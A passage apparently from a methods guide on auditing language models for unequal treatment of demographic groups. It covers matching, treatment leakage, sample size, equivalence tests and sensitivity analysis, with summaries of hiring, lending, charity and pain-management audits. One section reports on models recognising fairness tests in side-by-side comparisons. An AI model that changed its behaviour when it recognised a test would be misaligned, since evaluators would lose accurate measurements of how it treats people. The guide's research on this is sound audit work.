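Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem of adjusting for a discriminatory criterion with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees and had little to do with the work. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the court objected to the diploma rule itself. Similarly, lenders once refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, and a study that adjusted for neighbourhood would have found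 no discrimination.

The researchers' main example uses 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups as for white people. Adjusting for everything officers had recorded reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

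But officers may have been acting on details that had little to do with weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore used all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared frisk rates among people with similar chances. The disparities were substantially larger than in the regression that adjusted for everything. On average, the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon than the Black people they stopped (an estimated 2.7% compared with 1.5%).

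A test of the method used simulated stops in which officers never used race but relied on other details in ways that didn't match the risk. Among people of equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The regression with every control found almost no disparity, which correctly reflected that the officers hadn't used race but missed the effect of the details they did use. The risk-based method recovered both figures almost exactly.

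An auditor could adapt this to the style example by asking experts to rate how hard each request is to answer, without telling them who sent it. If informal requests are no harder than the others, adjusting for difficulty leaves the 12-point gap intact. If they are harder because they leave out important facts, the adjustment will remove only the part of the gap due to that added difficulty.

The method depends on a good measure of what would justify the decision. Police learn whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so Jung and colleagues had to assume that people with the same recorded details were equally likely to have one whether or not officers frisked them. They also tested how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. An auditor of refusals has a harder problem, because nobody observes what would have happened if the model had answered. Expert ratings are a substitute,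 but the experts could share the model's biases.

### When the text reveals the group

Matching on text can control for traits the auditor did not intend to control for. An embedding can reflect a text's dialect, its politeness and phrases such as "as a mum of three", as well as its meaning. Suppose group B mostly writes in a dialect that few members of group A use. The closest matches for B's requests may then be the few requests from A in the same dialect. If the model answers that dialect badly, both requests in each pair will get bad answers, and the measured gap between the groups will vanish.

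Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, studied a related problem. Researchers often use text to adjust for a confounder they can't measure directly, but the text may also reveal who received the treatment. The researchers simulated documents in which some paragraphs reflected the confounder and others the treatment. The true effect of the treatment was 5:

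| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The confounder itself | 5.5 |
| Neither the confounder nor the text | −2.3 |
| The full text | −7.0 |
| The text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| The text with some confounder paragraphs missing too | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the full text gave a worse estimate than ignoring it. The text predicted the treatment almost perfectly, so the estimated propensity scores were close to 0 or 1 and the groups hardly overlapped. Removing the treatment paragraphs brought the estimate much closer to the true value.

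This is one simulation, in which the researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to remove. In a real request, a dialect or a polite tone can run through every sentence. An audit also differs from the simulation because group membership can influence the whole text, including its topic. The auditor can't remove everything it influenced, and has to decide which parts are legitimate reasons for a different answer.

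An auditor can check for the problem by training a classifier to predict each user's group from the embeddings. If it is nearly always right, the groups overlap little. But the classifier may be relying on topic, so the auditor should compare it with one that uses only the topic labels. If the embeddings predict group much better, they probably contain other signs of identity. The risk varies with the material. Janzen and colleagues' classifier predicted gender correctly for only about 62% of coding prompts not used to train it, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right for 58%.

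The auditor could also restate every request in plain, standard wording and match on the restatements. This keeps the content and drops most of the style. The person or model writing the restatements may misunderstand an unfamiliar dialect, so someone who knows the dialect should check a sample.

### Justifying each feature

Health-care researchers already have a way to decide which features to balance. As Leavitt recounts, the US Institute of Medicine decided in 2002 that a racial difference in care is not a disparity if it reflects patients' needs or preferences. Later researchers therefore held health fixed when they compared racial groups but let income and education differ, because being poorer does not justify worse care.

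An auditor can apply a similar rule to requests. To judge whether a model treats groups fairly, balance on a feature only if it was present before the model responded and would justify giving different responses to two people *in the same group*. The auditor should write down the reason for each feature before looking at the outcomes. For a chatbot that gives advice, the choices might look like this:

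| Feature | Reason | Balance on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the request | Some subjects call for more caution | Yes |
| Missing facts, such as a patient's age | The model can't answer as well without them | Yes |
| Dialect, hedging or politeness | The user is asking for the same thing | No |
| Topic of an earlier, unrelated chat | It has no bearing on the right answer | No |
| Reading level | It may show what the user can follow, or only how they write | Report both ways |
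| Whether the model answered | The model's own behaviour produced it | No |

The answers can change with the task. A polite request for a cover letter doesn't call for a plainer letter, but someone who writes a birthday message in a chatty style may well want a chatty reply.

The rule applies only to judging a gap. A developer who wants to know why the gap exists may have good reason to adjust for dialect or hedging. If the gap disappears after the adjustment, that suggests where to look for the problem, but the developer shouldn't report that there was no problem.

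Suppose a chatbot answers 20% of formally worded medical requests and 5% of formally worded coding requests badly, and informal wording raises each rate by 10 percentage points. In group B, 80% of requests are medical, and 70% of the requests on each topic are informal. In group A, 20% of requests are medical, and 20% of the requests on each topic are informal. Group B gets bad answers 24% of the time and group A 10%, a raw gap of 14 points. Adjusting for topic reduces the gap to 5 points, and adjusting for style as well reduces it to zero.

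By the rule above, the auditor should judge the chatbot by the 5-point figure, because topic can justify a different rate of bad answers but informal wording can't. Someone might reasonably argue, though, that a chatbot for the public should answer medical questions as reliably as coding ones. The auditor should therefore publish all three figures, so that a reader who disagrees with adjusting for topic can use the 14-point figure instead.

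## Judging a gap that shrinks or disappears

A gap can lose statistical significance after balancing because it has shrunk, or because balancing discarded so many requests that the auditor can no longer measure it. The loss of significance alone therefore doesn't show equal treatment.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 12% of 3,600 requests from group B and 9% of 3,600 from group A. The raw gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.4. Strict matching leaves 600 requests from each group, and among these the chatbot refuses 11% of B's and 9% of A's. The adjusted gap is 2 points, with an interval of −1.4 to 5.4, which includes both zero and the original 3 points. Even if matching had left the gap unchanged, it would not have been significant with so few requests.

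### How many requests an audit needs

An auditor can estimate the necessary sample in advance:

n per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual refusal rate and d is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect, both as proportions. The rule gives the audit an 80% chance, called its *power*, of finding a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level. This requires the true gap to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The squared standard error of a difference between two proportions is 2p(1 − p)/n, so the multiplier in the rule is 2 × 2.8², which is 15.7, or 16 when rounded.

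At a refusal rate of 10%, an audit with 3,600 requests per group can detect a gap of 2 points. With the 600 per group left after matching, it can detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports 52 biases that averaged 3.4 points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Its search could find only biases that were large enough to detect, so others may be smaller.

Paired prompts need fewer requests. If the two copies get different decisions in 4% of pairs, about 780 pairs can detect a 2-point gap.

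The rule assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is untrue when many responses come from the same user or test case. Young and Matthews used six medical cases of their own in their pain-management audit. They compared the observed result with the results from every possible way of reversing the signs of the six cases' differences. There are 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. After correction for comparing seven patient identities with the reference patient, no result from those cases could have been significant, however many responses the researchers collected.

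### Testing whether a gap is small enough

An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one tests whether the gap is above −2 and the other whether it is below +2. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the gap is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

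The test can give a different answer from an ordinary significance test. These examples assume a refusal rate of about 10% and a margin of 2 points:

| Adjusted gap | Requests per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 600 | −1.4 to 5.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 | Unresolved |
| 0.2 points | 10,000 | −0.6 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Within the margin |
| 0.8 points | 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.3 | A real gap, but within the margin |
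| 3.5 points | 10,000 | 2.7 to 4.3 | 2.8 to 4.2 | A gap larger than the margin |

With 600 requests per group, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, so even an observed gap of zero could not have shown that the true gap is within 2 points. If the true gap is zero, an auditor needs about 3,850 requests per group for an 80% chance of showing this.

Choosing a margin means judging how much unequal treatment matters, and an auditor who chooses after seeing the results can always pick a margin that the data satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data but treats them only as bounds on what it has ruled out, and calls a result inconclusive when the bound is too wide. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the tightest bound its data support, to avoid choosing a margin. An auditor can fix a margin beforehand and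 also publish the bound. In the first row of the table the bound is 4.8 points, so the audit has ruled out only larger gaps.

### Checking that the audit could find a gap

Another check is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the audit detects it. In the refusal example, the auditor could relabel answers as refusals for 3% of group B's requests, chosen at random, then repeat the matching and the analysis. If the audit usually misses the extra 3 points, finding no gap in the original data is weak evidence that none exists.

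An auditor can also check for over-matching by planting a disparity. They could add bad answers only to informally worded requests, which B sends more often. If balancing removes the resulting gap, the audit would also miss a chatbot that really served informal writers worse.

But changing recorded answers tests only the analysis, not whether the task allowed the model to treat people differently. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case description. The models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their responses, so they showed almost no difference between patients but also hardly assessed pain. The researchers removed the ratings before the main audit.

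Some measures of bias can hide even a large gap. Many auditors report a *flip rate*, the proportion of decisions that change when the user's identity changes, and compare it with the noise floor, the proportion that change when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that for a yes-or-no decision on a given request:

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' noise floors + (difference in probability)²

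Suppose a model refuses a request 50% of the time for group A and 60% for group B. Two responses to A will differ 50% of the time, and two responses to B 48% of the time. The flip rate between A and B is the average of those two rates (49%) plus the square of the 10-point gap (1%), or 50%, which is the same as A's noise floor. The gap is invisible in that comparison, but obvious if the auditor subtracts one group's refusal rate from the other's.

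### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons and there are no real gaps, about two will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0014.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/36, the second with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and reports that result along with all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

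Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons, the smallest gap that 3,600 requests per group can detect rises from 2 points to 2.9. A finding that no difference survived correction is therefore even weaker evidence of equal treatment than an ordinary non-significant result, unless the auditor also reports how large a gap the data rule out.

Summarising many groups in a single number causes a related error. An early draft by Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the typical difference between two identical runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random scores have a range that is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. Nearly all of the apparent disparity therefore came from comparing six scores with two.

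### The findings from FairFund-Bench

Audits have disagreed about whether models favour or penalise minorities, even when they tested the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that the question format could explain this. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, used names to signal each person's race and gender, and gave the appeals to 14 models. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, or divided $10,000 among them.

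| Compared with white claimants | Rated alone | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher (0.05 to 0.14) | No difference found |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.044 positions lower (−0.002 to 0.090) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher (0.005 to 0.09) | 0.067 positions lower (0.017 to 0.116) |

The direction of the differences seemed to reverse between ratings and rankings, although all the differences are small. The three advantages in the ratings are clearly different from zero, but in the rankings only the penalty for Asian claimants is.

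When appeals were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the appeals also described different circumstances, which disguised the test, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious audits understate disparities. But these figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences between models can't cancel out. Varied appeals leave more room for chance differences than identical ones, so some of the increase may be noise.

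### Hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they took 12 applications from the public set that Morla and colleagues released and paired each one with the same 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. In this fully crossed design, every group has the same applications, so differences in their quality can't produce a gap.

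The five models were Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in sets of four. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. Including the follow-up experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

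The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against white applicants, and women against men). None was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Their main test, fixed before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants changed with the format. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval includes a reversal as large as the published one.

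The equivalence tests are more informative. The researchers took their margins from the published effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. These are the results for Black applicants for jobs, compared with white ones:

| Outcome | Estimated gap (95% interval) | Margin | Bound the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.090 | 0.084 |
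| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The models may rate Black applicants slightly higher, but by less than the published amount, so the rating result is not evidence of exact equality. Taken alone, the result is just significant, and it is in the same direction as the published advantage for Black claimants, at about half the size. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074. This implies an uncorrected p-value of roughly 0.003, so an auditor who had planned only that comparison would have reported a clear gap.

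The original ranking sample was too small to rule out the published penalty, so the researchers added 600 sets of applicants to the first 150. They disclose that they did this after seeing the first estimate. The study still can't exclude a penalty of the published size in lending or triage, where the smallest gaps it could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both above the margin. The enlarged comparison also covers only Black applicants, while the published ranking penalty was clearest for Asian claimants.

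As a further check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the triage rankings. The audit estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The audit could therefore detect a large disparity, but not one as small as those in dispute.

They also gave the original charity appeals to the same five models. Both estimates had the same sign as the published ones, but both intervals included zero. It is unclear whether the reversal is specific to charity appeals, to the older models or to some other feature of the original test.

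### A gap that came from different applications

In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran repeated some of the hiring ratings with two reworded versions of the instructions to see whether the wording mattered. With the first version, applicants with Black names scored 0.42 points lower than those with white names, or 0.32 standard deviations. The interval for the standardised gap was −0.42 to −0.22, so chance was not a plausible explanation. A trivial change of wording appeared to have turned a slight advantage for applicants with Black names into a substantial penalty.

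But the two groups no longer had the same applications. To save requests, the researchers had given each application only some of the names. They distributed the names by moving through the list in steps that shared a common factor with the number of applications, which tied some applications to particular groups. Similarly, if a dealer arranges a deck in a repeating order of heart, spade, club, diamond and deals it to 12 players, each player gets cards of only one suit.

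The applications that received Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original instruction, they had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those that received white names. This table compares the gap in each version with the difference in quality between the applications:

| Instruction | Black names | White names | Gap in rating | Gap in application quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
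| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names redistributed | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names redistributed | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

When the researchers compared how the two wordings affected Black and white names on the same applications, the estimated effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.06. They then repeated the experiment with every group represented equally on every application, and the estimate was +0.01.

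The second rewording had the same fault and almost the same raw gap, yet the initial regression estimated its racial gap at +0.01. An auditor who looked only at the regression results might have concluded that only one of the wordings triggered discrimination. A table of the applications each group received would have revealed the fault in both.

Balancing was clearly right in this case because the researchers had assigned the names. Race could not have made some applications weaker, so adjusting for quality could not hide any effect of race. With real applicants, someone would have to argue that the measure of quality was fair.

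### List position, ties and recognising the test

In the disguised rankings, applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the study was too imprecise to establish that listing order matters more. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also reports that most models tended to prefer the first candidate.

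Position can create a false gap if an auditor doesn't vary the order. If one group came first in half of the lists and another never did, an advantage of 0.11 positions would produce a gap of about 0.055, close to the published penalty for Asian claimants.

The models tied the four applications in a set every time they were identical except for the names. They also tied every set in which the applicants had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which suggests they weren't hiding a preference because they recognised a test of racial bias. Lukk had suggested that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally between people whose need had different causes. But the cause of someone's need may be a reason to treat them differently, so a hobby is the better comparison. Either way, a tie between identical applications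 is weak evidence of how a model would choose between applicants who differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models their earlier prompts and asked what each one was for. Given a list of options, the models identified the obvious racial comparisons as fairness tests 100% of the time. But they also chose that option for 74% of placebo sets, which contained no comparison between groups, so the list must have suggested many of the answers.

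When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models called 89% of the obvious comparisons fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications. Recognition is therefore a plausible problem for side-by-side comparisons of identical applicants, and less so for the ratings. However, recognising a test may not change a model's decisions, and a model that gives another answer may still have recognised the test.

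### The pain-management audit

Young and Matthews's November 2026 audit also found mostly null results, and they tried to bound how large any real difference could be. Besides their own six cases, they used 50 written by a clinician, each with a question about whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. Within each case, they compared seven combinations of race and sex with a white man. They treated the case rather than the individual response as the unit of evidence.

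Although none of their 1,386 comparisons survived correction across the whole study, how much that rules out depends on the outcome. For the 50 clinician-written cases, there were 238 comparisons of each outcome:

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, from 0 to 10 | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain rating, from 0 to 10 | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
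| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose recommended | 5 percentage points | 118 |

The evidence of near-equal pain ratings is strong, but for high doses, half of the comparisons could not rule out a gap of 5 points, which could matter if a hospital used the model for thousands of patients. Nine of the 17 model configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they had little room to offer it more often to anyone else.

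The result also depends on which comparisons the researchers correct together. When they corrected separately for each combination of model, cue type and outcome, six differences remained significant. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients, by up to 0.17 points in pain rating or about 10 percentage points in opioid offers. Neither of the audit's two studies was preregistered, so these results are exploratory, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran had fixed their main test beforehand.

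One small pattern shows why an auditor needs several names per group. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. The average difference was 0.133 points when the white man was called Greg Baker, but 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh, the study's other white male name. If Greg Baker had been the only reference name, the researchers might have reported a racial and gender difference that was mostly a reaction to one name.

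### When a gap survives

A gap that remains after balancing could still come from something the auditor didn't record. *Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain it. If a feature has the same effect on refusals in both groups, then:

gap explained = effect of the feature on refusals × difference in how common it is

Suppose an auditor adjusts for topic and finds that a chatbot still refuses group B 5 percentage points more often than group A. The unrecorded feature might be whether a question mentions taking more than the recommended dose. If a mention raises the refusal rate by 50 points, it would have to be 10 points more common in B's requests to explain the whole gap. If it raises the rate by only 10 points, it would have to be 50 points more common. Because the auditor has already adjusted for topic, these must be differences between the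 groups' requests on the same topic.

Recorded features help show whether such a difference is plausible. In the earlier example of medical and coding requests, refusal rates differed by 18 points between topics and the topic mix differed by 60 points between the groups, which explained 10.8 points of the gap. An unrecorded feature that explained about half as much could account for a gap of 5 points. If no recorded feature explains close to 5 points, the gap is harder to dismiss. The auditor should repeat the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. With an interval of 3 to 7 points, a feature that raises refusals by 50 points would need to be only 6 points more common in B for the interval to reach zero.

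Researchers often do the calculation with ratios, using a figure called the *E-value*:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is the ratio of the two groups' adjusted refusal rates. If B's rate is twice A's, R is 2 and E is about 3.4. An unrecorded feature could explain the difference if it were 3.4 times as common in B and made refusal 3.4 times as likely. If one of those ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

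The analysis doesn't show whether such a feature exists. The auditor can look for one by reading a random sample of requests from each group, without seeing who sent them or how the model responded, and counting how often a suspected feature appears.

An unrecorded feature can also hide a gap, for example if B's questions are milder than A's. An adjusted gap of zero therefore needs the same analysis as a gap of 5 points.

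### What the auditor should report

Readers need enough information to tell a gap that has shrunk from one that the audit can no longer measure. For the example at the start of this section, the main entries might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw gap and interval | 3.0 points (1.6 to 4.4) |
| Adjusted gap and interval | 2.0 points (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| Features balanced, with reasons | Topic and missing facts, because both can justify a different response |
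| Sample kept | 600 of 3,600 requests from each group |
| Balance after matching | Standardised differences below 0.1 for every chosen feature |
| Overlap | Half of B's requests had no close counterpart from A |
| Smallest gap the audit could reliably detect | 4.9 points |
| Equivalence test | Not within the 2-point margin; gaps above 4.8 points ruled out |
| Planted disparity | How often the audit found an added gap of 3 points |
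| Number of comparisons | All those tested, and the correction used |
| Unrecorded differences | A feature adding 20 points to refusals could explain the gap if it were 10 points more common in B |
| Alternative specifications | Gaps of 1.7 to 2.6 points from four other methods fixed in advance |

An auditor with these results should report that the adjusted gap is unresolved and include the results for each topic and each identity cue.

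The alternatives should include changes to the prompt as well as to the statistics. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two sets of fairness questions in 22 formats, varying how the answer options were labelled and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. The choice of format typically accounted for more than half of the variation in a model's bias scores, and some scores changed sign.

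Those results are less dramatic than they sound. The questions stayed the same, so the only source of variation besides format was randomness between repeated runs, and even a modest effect of format could account for most of the total variation. Many of the sign changes were also between a clear bias and almost none, such as +0.079 and −0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. Still, an auditor who could choose among 22 formats after seeing the scores could make the same model look biased or nearly fair.

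An auditor who fixes the specifications in advance can still correct a mistake in the plan. Morla and colleagues had planned to correct for every test they ran, then realised that some tests used overlapping data and would count the same evidence twice. They changed the rule and published the results under each version. Four differences survived under the new rule, six under the original and three under a stricter correction.
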